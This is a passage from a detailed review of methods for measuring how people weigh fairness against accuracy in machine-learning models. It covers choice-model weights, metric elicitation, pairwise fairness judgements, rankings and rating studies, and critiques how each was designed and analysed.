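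Workers may also have preferred the model with equal false positive rates over the one with equal accuracy because it was more accurate overall. It was 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other, which averages 66% if the groups are the same size. The other model was 61% accurate for both. The two models' average false positive rates were almost identical. A worker who cared only about overall accuracy would therefore have made the same choice as one who cared about equal false positive rates, unless the group with 79% accuracy made up less than about 31% of defendants.

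The workers' ratings also cast doubt on whether fairness and accuracy are separate goods to trade against each other. Of all participants, 39% rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. One wrote that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of both groups "still seems like a high error rate". This worker considered a high error rate unfair even when it was the same for both groups. Someone who thinks this way has no single weight for fairness against accuracy, because accuracy is part of what they mean by fairness.

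In the conditions that set false positives against accuracy, 66% of workers would have preferred a human judge to either model when Black defendants were disadvantaged, and 81% when white defendants were.

### Seven weights from twenty choices

Harrison and colleagues asked each worker about one pair of models, which is enough to compare groups of workers but not to estimate an individual's weights. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, tried to estimate seven weights for every participant. They recruited 1,100 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 837 after checks for attention and completeness. Each participant made 20 choices, each between two models that predict whether a job applicant will be hired.

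Each question listed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether they were actually hired, and what each model predicted. Participants chose the "better" model. The two models' predictions differed for only two applicants, who were highlighted in yellow, and both models were correct about the other eight.

Yokota and Nakao then fitted a discrete choice model, which works like Bradley–Terry except that it builds each option's score from measured features:

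ln [P(choose 1) / P(choose 2)] = β₁ × (difference in metric 1) + … + β₇ × (difference in metric 7)

Each β is the weight a person gives to one metric. Four metrics measure performance: accuracy, sensitivity (the share of hired applicants whom the model predicted would be hired), specificity (the share of rejected applicants whom it predicted would be rejected) and precision (the share of predicted hires who were hired). The other three are meant to measure fairness. Disparate impact is the rate of positive predictions for Black applicants divided by the rate for White applicants, equal opportunity is the same ratio for sensitivity, and the third is a version of "counterfactual fairness".

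A computer procedure called k-means then sorted participants with similar weights into five clusters:

| Cluster | People | Higher weight on | Lower weight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness | Disparate impact |
| D | 29 | No clear priority | Equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness, most performance metrics |
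| E | 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equal opportunity, sensitivity |

Clusters A and B, which contain 89% of the participants, show no marked preference on any fairness metric. Yokota and Nakao conclude that many people are more interested in performance than in fairness. The participants were unusual, since 94.8% said they had experience developing a machine-learning model, but the measurement itself raises larger doubts.

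Someone who thinks fairness matters a great deal may still take a question about which predictor is "better" to be about accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the formula cannot represent a preference for equality. Disparate impact equals 1 when both races receive positive predictions at the same rate. But the formula, as Yokota and Nakao give it, multiplies this ratio by a weight, which implies that a person with a positive weight prefers a ratio of 1.5, which favours Black applicants, to exact equality. Someone who wants equality would choose 1 over 1.5, which suggests a negative weight, but would also choose 1 over 0.5, which suggests a positive one. Over many tables leaning in both directions, these choices would pull the estimated weight towards zero and make the person look indifferent to equality. The equal opportunity ratio has the same problem, and using each ratio's distance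 from 1 would fix it.

Yokota and Nakao's third fairness metric, counterfactual fairness, is the number of high-expertise applicants predicted to be hired divided by the number of all applicants. The term normally means that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group, but this formula does not include race. A model that approves everyone gets the highest possible score, and a model that approves two skilled White applicants and rejects two skilled Black ones scores the same as a model that does the reverse. A high weight on this metric shows that someone wants skilled people hired, which is partly how Yokota and Nakao interpret cluster C.

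### Can twenty answers separate seven metrics?

Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that some of their metrics overlap, and the design makes the overlap worse. The two models gave opposite predictions for two applicants and correct predictions for the rest, so only two kinds of question were possible. In about half of the questions, one model made no mistakes and the other made two. Choosing the model with no mistakes is consistent with caring about any of the four performance metrics. In the other half, each model made one mistake.

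Precision and specificity both fall below 100% only when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired, so in these questions the model with better specificity never had worse precision. Clusters A and B differ in which of the two measures they value more, but no participant ever had to trade one measure off against the other. The estimates can distinguish these preferences only through small differences in how much each measure falls. If five of the ten applicants were hired, for instance, one false positive lowers specificity to 80% and precision to 83%. One passage of the paper's discussion also swaps the descriptions of clusters A and B.

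Accuracy adds more overlap between the measures, because it is an exact average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many applicants were really hired and how many were not. If the share hired were the same in every table, infinitely many sets of weights on the measures would predict the same choices. Because the share varies, the weights can in principle be estimated, but 20 yes-or-no answers provide little data for estimating them.

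Weights are also hard to estimate for very consistent participants. Yokota and Nakao use maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. If some set of weights predicts all 20 answers correctly, doubling those weights always makes the answers more probable, so there is no best estimate and the numbers depend on when the software stops. With seven freely varying metrics, someone who answered by tossing a coin would give answers that some set of weights predicts perfectly about 8% of the time. Yokota and Nakao rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, which keeps the numbers finite but does not determine their proportions.

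All these uncertainties carry over to the clusters, which matters when researchers treat the clusters as evidence that people hold different values. The smallest clusters also have too few people to describe well. For example, Cluster E's association with being non-white is based on four people. Researchers could check the method by simulating participants with known weights, having them answer the same 20 questions, and seeing whether it recovers the weights and the clusters. It would also help to estimate all participants' weights together, so that each person's estimate also draws on the other participants' answers.

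### Finding one weight by search

Metric elicitation starts with a simpler problem and chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has a sense of how serious different diagnostic mistakes are but has never put numbers on them. The method aims to recover those numbers from the doctor's choices between models.

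Suppose the doctor thinks that missing a cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient's probability of cancer is p, the doctor should want a positive prediction when 7p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/8, or 0.125. A different ratio would give a different threshold, so finding the doctor's preferred threshold is enough to find the ratio.

The doctor's satisfaction rises as the threshold approaches 0.125 from either side, so there is a single peak. The search narrows in on it as follows:

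1. Take the full range of thresholds, from 0 to 1, and build models at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the doctor to compare each model with the next, which takes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range around the point where the doctor's preference turns.
4. Repeat within that half until the range is narrow enough.

After 20 questions, in five rounds of four, the range is 1/32 wide, and each further round halves it again. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

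Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, describe the first implementation of metric elicitation with real people. Ten participants compared breast-cancer models using charts that showed how many of 100 patients each model classified correctly and incorrectly. The weights recovered from their answers implied that they considered a missed cancer 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, with six of the ten at 6 or 7. Each participant then compared 15 random pairs. The weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's answers, and at least 87% for nine of the ten.

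Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for judging this result. Random pairs of models often present an easy choice, and a rule such as "pick the model that misses fewer cancers" might predict many of the same answers. Using one participant's weights to predict another's choices would show how much estimating each person's weights improves the predictions.

In interviews afterwards, every participant knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Ali and colleagues take this as support for asking people to compare models rather than name a ratio. It could also mean that some participants had no definite ratio in mind. The search would still produce one for them, because it always ends with a number.

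### What happens when an answer is wrong

The 2019 theory allows for wrong answers only when the two models' values to the respondent differ by no more than some amount, ε. The possible error in the final weight then grows with the square root of ε, because satisfaction is nearly flat around its peak. Halving the distance from the peak cuts the loss of satisfaction to about a quarter, so the comparisons become hard to judge while the threshold is still some way from the right place.

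Real respondents also make mistakes on easy questions, which can cause larger errors in the estimate. Suppose the doctor mistakenly prefers the model at 0.5 to the one at 0.25 in the first round and answers everything else correctly. The search keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes the true value of 0.125. The later answers, though correct, can only move the estimate towards the lower end of that range, and it finishes at about 0.27. This gives a cost ratio of 2.8 instead of 7.

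Repeating questions is an obvious remedy. If each answer is right with probability 0.86 and the repeats are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.947

In a simplified search with five halvings, each decided by one answer, the chance that all five answers are right is 0.86⁵, or 47%. Taking the majority of three answers at each step raises the chance of five correct decisions to 76%, but requires 15 questions instead of five.

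Repeating a question helps less when the two models are close, which is also when people are least consistent. Models in the first round are 0.25 apart on the threshold scale, but by the fifth they are less than 0.02 apart, a difference that may not change any patient's prediction. If the chance of a right answer falls to 0.55, taking the majority of three answers raises it only to 0.57, and at 0.5 it doesn't raise it at all. People may also remember their previous answer and repeat it, which makes the three answers look more reliable than they are.

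Mistaken answers would have less effect on a search that never permanently discards a value. The Bayesian method that Srivastava and colleagues used to identify fairness definitions works this way, so later answers can correct for a wrong one. The same approach could keep a probability for every possible weight and stop once further questions no longer narrowed the range. This would give a realistic margin of error for each person.

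### Adding fairness to the search

So far the search has recovered only the costs of errors, with no mention of groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extend it to fairness. For two groups, they suppose that a person wants the lowest value of

(1 − λ) × Σ aᵢrᵢ + λ × Σ bᵢdᵢ

Here rᵢ is the overall rate of one type of error, such as false negatives, and dᵢ is the gap in that rate between the groups. The a's are the penalties for errors, the b's are the penalties for gaps, and λ is the trade-off between the two, as in the formula for the three-model survey.

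All three parts affect every choice, so the method measures them one at a time. It starts with pairs of models that treat both groups identically, so there are no gaps and any preference must come from the weights people give to errors. Next, it gives one group a model that makes the same prediction for everybody and varies the other group's error rates. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, so the gaps become simple differences, and the method can subtract the known error weights to find the penalties for gaps. Once both sets of weights are known, a search along a single line finds λ.

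The recovered weights are guaranteed to be close to the true ones after a number of questions that grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. This holds only if the formula above describes the person, the person errs only on near-ties, and λ is neither 0 nor 1. The search for λ relies on the weights found earlier, so errors in those weights carry over to λ. In the theorem, part of the possible error in λ grows with the fourth root of ε, the size of the near-ties on which the person may err, so halving that part requires an ε 16 times smaller.

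The "query-efficient" method also needs many questions. By the paper's count, the simplest case, with two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, takes about 550 questions at the precision used in the simulations. Three groups and three possible predictions take about 6,000. A looser tolerance would reduce these numbers, but the questions would still be strange to ask a person. In the second stage, for instance, a respondent might have to compare two lenders that both refuse every applicant from group Y and differ only in how they treat group X. Many people would find both unacceptable, and their choice between them might reveal little about how they would weigh ordinary disparities.

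The evidence for this method comes from simulated respondents, whose answers a computer generated from the formula the method assumes. The method recovered their weights closely and ranked real models almost exactly as these respondents would have, which confirms that it works when its assumptions hold. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to more complicated formulas and includes a preliminary study with ten people, partly to test the assumptions about noise. That study also concerned the costs of errors in a yes-or-no prediction, not gaps between groups. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, suggests that groups of ethicists or other decision makers could answer the fairness questions, but the user study in that thesis is again about cancer diagnosis.

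A smaller experiment could test the most important part with ordinary respondents. It would fix the meaning of error and gap in advance, as the three-model survey does, and search only for λ. Some questions would narrow the gap by helping the worse-off group, and others would narrow it while harming both groups. If a person's λ differed sharply between the two kinds of question, no single weight would describe how that person trades accuracy for equality.

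## What is learned by comparing two people instead of two models?

Few respondents have ever had to judge a false negative rate, which describes a whole group, but most have seen two people treated differently and thought it unfair. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) argue that people often cannot spell out their idea of fairness but can recognise unfair treatment in a particular case. In their example, after an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, the tennis player James Blake tweeted that he had said worse and escaped a penalty. Without stating a general rule, Blake compared the two cases and concluded that the umpire should have treated Williams as leniently as other umpires had treated him.

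Respondents who compare two people also don't have to choose from a fixed list of fairness definitions. They can ignore race, discount a criminal record that heavy policing may have lengthened, or follow a rule that nobody has written down.

### From four answers to a trained model

Jung and colleagues allow four answers about each pair. Each answer limits p, the model's chance of giving a person the favourable decision:

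| Answer | Constraint on the model |
|---|---|
| Treat Williams and Blake alike | p(Williams) = p(Blake) |
| Treat Williams at least as well as Blake | p(Williams) ≥ p(Blake) |
| Treat Blake at least as well as Williams | p(Blake) ≥ p(Williams) |
| They may be treated differently | None |

Respondents compare two people's treatment without judging what either deserves. A model that gives everybody the same decision therefore satisfies any set of answers, and only the training data push the model towards correct decisions. Jung and colleagues defend this by separating fairness from justice. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly. They had hit him without provocation, but they were doing the same to everyone else.

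Exact constraints would rule out most useful models, so the framework has two settings that loosen them. One is the tolerance, γ (gamma), which sets how large a gap must be to count as a violation. Suppose a respondent wants Williams treated at least as well as Blake, and an umpire lets Blake off 80% of the time and Williams 50%. With γ at 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance by 0.2.

The budget, η (eta), limits the average excess over all the pairs, with each excess weighted by the share of respondents who want that constraint. Suppose γ is 0. Half the respondents want Williams treated at least as well as Blake, and 70% want her treated at least as well as John McEnroe, whom the umpire lets off 90% of the time. Three players form three pairs, and a constraint can run in either direction, so there are six possible constraints. The average is

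(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6 ≈ 0.072

This umpire would fail with η at 0.07. A larger η lets a model break a few constraints badly to gain accuracy. With η at 0, the model has to satisfy every constraint to within γ, even one that only a single respondent asked for.

Training means finding the most accurate model within these limits. Jung and colleagues set it up as a game that two algorithms play over many rounds. In each round, one algorithm sets a penalty for breaking each constraint, raising it for constraints that earlier models broke. The other finds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, so a person can have a 60% chance of a yes even though each model answers only yes or no. Jung and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest error the limits permit, provided the second algorithm finds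 the best model every time. Finding the best model can be very hard computationally, so their experiment used a fast approximation, which settled within 1,000 rounds.

### What 43 students' answers did to a model

The experiment used COMPAS records for 5,829 Florida defendants. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants and was shown their age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether they had reoffended. The students could say only whether the model should treat the two equally, not that one should be treated at least as well as the other, so two of the framework's four answers remain untested. The students were not stakeholders, but Jung and colleagues offer the study as a template for use with people the decisions affect, such as prison inmates.

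They then trained separate models for each student, with η set to 0 and a range of tolerances. Without constraints, a model misjudged 32% of defendants. The most demanding sets of constraints raised this to 50%, no better than chance. At a γ of 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the model's error was about 0.69, so the number of constraints accounts for roughly half the variation in error. Among students who set about 16 constraints, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

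Jung and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the nature of the constraints. The number of constraints linking a defendant who reoffended with one who did not had a weaker correlation with error, 0.49, even though a model that treats two such defendants alike will misjudge one of them.

The type of model may be part of the explanation. Fifty pairs contain at most 100 defendants, under 2% of the records. A model flexible enough to handle those defendants separately could give them all the same prediction and lose less than two points of accuracy. The experiment used linear models, which apply one set of weights to everyone, so treating one pair equally can change the predictions for thousands of other people. Two students with the same view of fairness could then produce quite different errors because they saw different pairs. Giving every student the same 50 pairs would remove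 this source of variation.

The results are also in-sample, meaning that Jung and colleagues measured error and fairness on the same records and pairs used for training. They point to a theorem showing that fairness carries over to new pairs when there are enough data. But with one student's 50 pairs, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Holding back ten of each student's pairs would have shown whether the model treated new people as that student wanted.

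Random pairs can differ in every respect, which makes the question harder than the tennis example suggests. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, most of whom had worked in the field. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the participants compared pairs of child-welfare cases, starting with pairs that differed in one factor, and explained their reasoning aloud. They were overloaded when the cases differed in many attributes. People may recognise unfairness easily when two cases are nearly the same, as Blake thought his and Williams's were, but find it much harder when they have to weigh six differences.

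### Links between equally deserving people

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, store judgements about pairs in a "fairness graph", which links people who deserve the same treatment. In their example, an academic recruiter knows that researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than researchers in machine learning. The recruiter may be unable to write a formula for the difference, but can still say that two candidates are equally strong.

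The method then learns a new numerical description of each person. It applies one penalty for distance between the descriptions of people with similar data and another for distance between those of people linked in the graph. A weight balances the two penalties. An ordinary classifier learns from the new descriptions and can judge new people for whom no links have been supplied.

No person compared pairs in Lahoti and colleagues' experiments. For invented university applicants, a computer program determined which ones were equally deserving. For American neighbourhoods, the researchers linked those whose residents had given them similar star ratings for crime and safety. For the COMPAS data, they ranked African-American defendants and all other defendants separately by COMPAS score, then linked people at the same level of the two rankings.

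The COMPAS links build in a definition of fairness. If the riskiest tenth of one group must receive the same decisions as the riskiest tenth of the other, and so on down the rankings, the result is demographic parity. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the links treat people at the same level of their groups' rankings as similar "irrespective of their true risk". The near-equal positive rates they report for this data set therefore follow from how the links were built, and are not evidence that people's own comparisons would produce the same result.

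The experiments suggest that a method like this could work with few judgements. In the neighbourhood data, the classifier was consistent with 68% of the links among new cases when trained on the full graph, and with 59% when trained on a tenth of the labels.

### Which traits justify unequal outcomes?

A "treat alike" answer does not show which facts about the two people mattered. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari try to identify those facts in their *Human-in-the-loop Framework*. They start from the economic idea that equally deserving people should have the same prospects of benefit whatever their circumstances. To apply it, a researcher has to know which traits count as circumstances, what makes a person deserving, and how much a decision benefits that person.

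Each of 90 Mechanical Turk workers answered 55 questions, using defendants based on the COMPAS data. In five, they judged whether it was acceptable for a trait to affect the decision. In 25, they chose which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and in the other 25, which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision. The two defendants differed in at most two attributes, partly to avoid the overload that Cheng and colleagues describe. The response model resembles Bradley–Terry, with a slightly different curve. The probability of choosing the first defendant is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, applied to the weighted differences between the two.

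| Fact about the defendant | Average weight on deserving leniency |
|---|---|
| Faces a felony charge | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
| Each prior conviction | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Not white | +0.11 |

Yaghini and colleagues are surprised that the charge outweighs the prior record, but they describe the charge as either a felony or not, and prior convictions as a count. Two extra convictions, at −0.50, would then matter more than a felony charge.

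The weights on race and gender are harder to explain. Most participants had said that race should not affect the decision, and opinion on gender leaned the same way, yet their choices gave weight to both. The average weights imply a 54% chance of choosing the non-white defendant as more deserving when two defendants differ only in race, and a 58% chance of choosing the woman when they differ only in gender.

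This does not necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. A minority of participants can produce an average effect, and the weight on race was 0.16 among liberals but only 0.01 among conservatives. The questions also offered no "equally deserving" option, so a person who thought race irrelevant still had to pick someone. Some participants remarked that biased courts give certain races longer criminal records. Someone who discounts a non-white defendant's convictions for this reason is using race to interpret the record, but a formula that adds up fixed weights can represent this only as leniency towards non-white defendants.

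### Dividing a loan

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, described a loan officer who has $50,000 to allocate between two applicants and knows how likely each is to repay. Participants rated the fairness of giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, dividing it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the two rates. Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates.

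In the first study, 200 Mechanical Turk workers who knew only the applicants' rates judged the proportional split fairer than the equal one, except when the rates were 55% and 50%, where the two splits differ by only $1,190 per applicant. They also rated the proportional split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but not when they were further apart.

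Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for calibrated fairness, which rewards people in proportion to merit. They contrast it with a rule against favouring a worse applicant over a better one. That rule permits all three splits, so they expected its supporters to rate them alike. But a person can accept the rule and still prefer one of the outcomes it permits, so the ratings are not evidence against the rule.

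A second study, with 1,800 new participants, added that one applicant was a black man and the other a white man. The proportional split remained popular, but race affected how people compared the other two:

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Fairer when the stronger applicant is white | Fairer when the stronger applicant is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 50% | $26,190, $23,810 | Equal | Equal |
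| 70%, 40% | $31,818, $18,182 | Equal | No clear difference |
| 90%, 10% | $45,000, $5,000 | No clear difference | Everything to the stronger |
| 100%, 20% | $41,667, $8,333 | No clear difference | Everything to the stronger |

Participants seem to have been more willing to give everything to the stronger applicant when that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action. A preference that is significant in one column but not in the other does not prove that the columns differ. However, a third study, which compared a man and a woman instead of people of two races, showed the same pattern, so a fluke is less likely.

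None of the definitions Saxena and colleagues tested lets race matter once the repayment rates are known, and people who judge whole rules often seem to agree that it shouldn't. In *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), participants viewed hiring algorithms that ignore age, gender and race more favourably than algorithms with no stated approach to fairness. The settings differ, but this contrast between judging rules and judging cases resembles the one between the trait questions and the paired choices in Yaghini and colleagues' study. A designer might leave race out of a model after asking people only about rules, but include it after learning from their judgments of cases.

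### When A is like B and B is like C

Suppose a respondent compares three loan applicants who differ only in income. A earns $40,000, B earns $45,000 and C earns $50,000. The respondent says to treat A like B and B like C, because $5,000 makes little difference, but refuses to treat A like C, because $10,000 does. Each answer is sensible. The same pattern could also come from a mistake, or from applicants who differ in more than income, if A and B had similar repayment records, B and C had similar incomes, and A and C were similar in neither.

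Suppose the answers are that A and B should have the same chance of a loan, that B and C should too, but that A and C should not. No model can follow all three exactly, because if A and B have the same chance, and B and C have the same chance, then so do A and C.

Jung and colleagues' method can still use these answers. They assume no similarity metric and do not require a respondent's answers to be consistent with each other, and a refusal to treat two people alike adds no constraint. With γ at 0, the trained model gives all three applicants the same chance, so the refusal has no effect. With γ at 0.1, it may give A 60%, B 70% and C 80%, which suits the respondent well, but it could equally give everyone 70%. Respondents cannot require a difference under this framework, because even "treat C at least as well as A" allows equal treatment.

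Suppose a respondent says to treat A and B alike, and B and C alike, but A and C differently. A method that assumes a metric has to fit one set of distances to all three answers. Under the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If "treat alike" means a distance of zero, then A and C are also at distance zero, and the method has to count one of the answers as a mistake. If it means a distance of up to 0.1, the method can fit all three answers by placing A and B 0.1 apart, B and C 0.1 apart, and A and C 0.2 apart. But no set of distances fits if the respondent considers A and C very different, say 0.5 apart, because the other two distances limit that distance to 0.2.

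Methods that allow for noise make the conflict less visible. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) fits a metric to answers about whether two people are comparable, using

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + e^d)

where d is the squared distance between them. If distance depends on income alone, the squared distance from A to C is four times that from A to B. The best fit to the three answers then has squared distances of about 0.47 and 1.88. It gives each "comparable" answer a probability of 77% and the refusal 74%, so all three together have a probability of only 43%. A respondent who gave these answers every time would look like someone who often wavers.

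In a fairness graph, A and C would have no link, but their links to B would still pull them together. If a researcher sorted people into classes of equals instead, as Lahoti and colleagues also propose, all three would land in one class and the refusal to match A with C would be lost. Ratings prevent the pattern from appearing, because if A and B have the same rating, and B and C do too, then A and C must match. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had 20 people rate the risk of 200 defendants on a five-point scale. Two of the study's three learning methods treat defendants with equal ratings as similar.

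The students' answers cannot show how common such patterns are, because 50 random pairs from 5,829 defendants will almost never include all three pairs among any three people. Choosing the pairs differently would solve this without adding questions. Ten defendants form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a student who compared every pair would reveal any such pattern among them. As a baseline, answering by coin toss would produce the pattern in an average of three out of eight triples. The pairs that students refused could also help explain why they refused. If a respondent ignores small differences and objects to large ones, refusals should become more frequent as the gap between two people grows, whereas mistaken refusals could occur on any pair.

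## Do pairing, rating, ranking and order change the answer?

Paired questions can reveal a pattern that ratings hide, such as when a respondent judges A and B equally fair, and B and C equally fair, but not A and C. More generally, the same view of fairness can produce different results in paired choices, ratings and rankings.

### What each format records

A paired choice records which model a respondent considers fairer, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of the preference from how consistently respondents choose one model over the other. If every respondent chooses A over B, A's estimated lead is infinite, even if each of them prefers A only slightly.

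A rating records how strong a person's judgment is, but people use the scale differently. Suppose Ann rates Model 1 at 3 and Model 2 at 4, while Ben, a more generous rater, gives them 6 and 7. Both put Model 2 one point ahead. If Ann had rated only Model 2 and Ben only Model 1, Model 1 would have led 6 to 4. When each person rates only one model, a study therefore needs enough people, assigned at random, for harsh and generous raters to balance out. Scales also vary between studies. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists measures ranging from a single seven-point question to short sets of five-point questions.

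Ratings can also miss small differences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators rated chatbot answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and compared them in pairs. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one answer. They may have noticed differences too small for the scale or weighed qualities other than helpfulness.

A ranking of three models contains three comparisons: A with B, B with C, and A with C. These comparisons are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

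### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, gives each model a positive number called its worth. This is e raised to the power of its Bradley–Terry score. The chance of choosing a model next is its worth divided by the total worth of the models still available. For the ranking A, B, C, this gives

P(A, B, C) = θ(A) / [θ(A) + θ(B) + θ(C)] × θ(B) / [θ(B) + θ(C)]

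where θ is the worth. If the worths are 5, 3 and 2, A comes first with probability 5/10, and B then beats C with probability 3/5. The ranking has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The same steps give the other five:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30.0% |
| A, C, B | 20.0% |
| B, A, C | 21.4% |
| B, C, A | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 12.5% |
| C, B, A | 7.5% |

A is above B in three of the rankings, whose probabilities add up to 62.5%. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability for that pair, 5/(5 + 3). *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) sets out how the Plackett–Luce formula also works when people rank only some of the models. Respondents who each rank three of ten models can therefore all contribute to one set of worths.

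Three separate paired choices with the same worths would match the order A, B, C 27% of the time and form a circle 21% of the time (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A). A ranking can't contain a circle, so it hides this inconsistency. An analyst who splits 100 rankings into 300 comparisons and treats them as independent will report margins of error that are too narrow.

Rankings are still efficient. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which compares algorithms' performance, notes that one result in a ranking gives information about how an algorithm compares with every other, while a Bradley–Terry comparison gives information about only one pair.

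The Plackett–Luce model assumes Luce's axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available (*Modelling rankings in R*, 2018). Fairness studies could easily break this rule. Suppose a study offers only A and B, with worths of 5 and 3, so that 37.5% of people prefer B. The researcher then adds a near-copy of A, with the same fault as A. Plackett–Luce predicts that B's share of first places will fall to 3/13, or 23%. But people who preferred B because it lacked that fault have no reason to switch, and the two copies will probably split A's supporters instead. The worths would then depend on which models the researcher included.

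### How kidney ratings became weights

Researchers can also use ratings to estimate which fairness definitions people care about. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) did this for a tool that helps US transplant surgeons decide whether to accept a donor kidney. The tool predicts how long a patient would wait for a better kidney and how likely the patient is to die before then.

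Participants saw ten sets of data, each describing one donor and ten possible recipients, with the tool's predictions and the surgeon's decision for each recipient. For every set, they gave the tool three ratings from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair), one for how it treated older and younger patients, one for women and men, and one for Black patients and others. Of the 85 people recruited, 83 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 75.

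Telukunta and colleagues compared three definitions of fairness. Independence requires the tool's predictions to have the same distribution in each group, as demographic parity does for yes-or-no decisions. Separation requires this only among patients for whom the surgeon made the same decision. Sufficiency requires patients with the same predictions to have the same chance of a transplant, whatever their group. The disparity under each definition is 0 when the groups match exactly and has no upper limit.

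The response model turns these disparities into a predicted rating in four steps:

1. Rescale the three disparities for a set of data to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply each by a weight for its definition, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the results.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal bands, one for each rating.
4. Allow for some randomness, and predict the most probable rating.

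A computer then searches for the weights that bring the predicted ratings closest to the actual ones. The results were:

| Groups compared | Independence: disparity, weight | Separation: disparity, weight | Sufficiency: disparity, weight | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.09, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.01, 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.23, 0.44 | 0.02, 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 4.10, 0.27 | 3.66, 0.39 | 1.08, 0.34 | 1 |

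Telukunta and colleagues conclude that participants strongly preferred separation and sufficiency, and considered the tool fair on gender and race but unfair on age. The weights for race best support the conclusion about separation and sufficiency. The weights for gender are fairly close to an even split of 0.33 each, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

The response model assumes that participants work out all three disparities in their heads, if only subconsciously. But each set of data included only one or two patients who received the kidney, so participants could rarely compare recipients from different groups, which separation requires.

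The rescaling also discards the size of the disparities. In every dataset, it puts the definition with the largest disparity at one end of the scale and the one with the smallest at the other, so a worst disparity of 0.30 has the same effect as one of 4.10. Telukunta and colleagues attribute the rating of 1 for age to the large disparities there, but this formula cannot produce that effect. The formula also contradicts the text, because it turns the largest disparity into 0, while in the text a total near 0 means fair. If both are taken literally, someone who cared only about separation would call the tool completely fair on gender, although separation is the definition the tool violates most.

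The ratings of 7 and 1 in the table are predictions, not averages of participants' answers. The search minimises squared error with one set of weights for everybody, so the 750 ratings affect the result only through ten averages, one for each data set and pair of groups. More participants would make those averages more precise but would not show which definition each participant prefers. In simulations where every participant cared only about independence, the method correctly gave it a weight of about 0.95. But when the simulated participants divided almost evenly among the three definitions, the preferred definition changed from one run to the next.

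### One at a time or side by side

Ratings also usually differ from paired choices in that a person can rate one model without seeing another. Psychologists call judging an option on its own "separate evaluation" and judging options together "joint evaluation". *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, 1992) showed that switching from one to the other can reverse a preference.

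Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot and judged possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw both, 75% judged the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one more acceptable. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that people care more about how their payoff compares with the other person's when they judge a single outcome, and more about their own payoff when they choose between outcomes.

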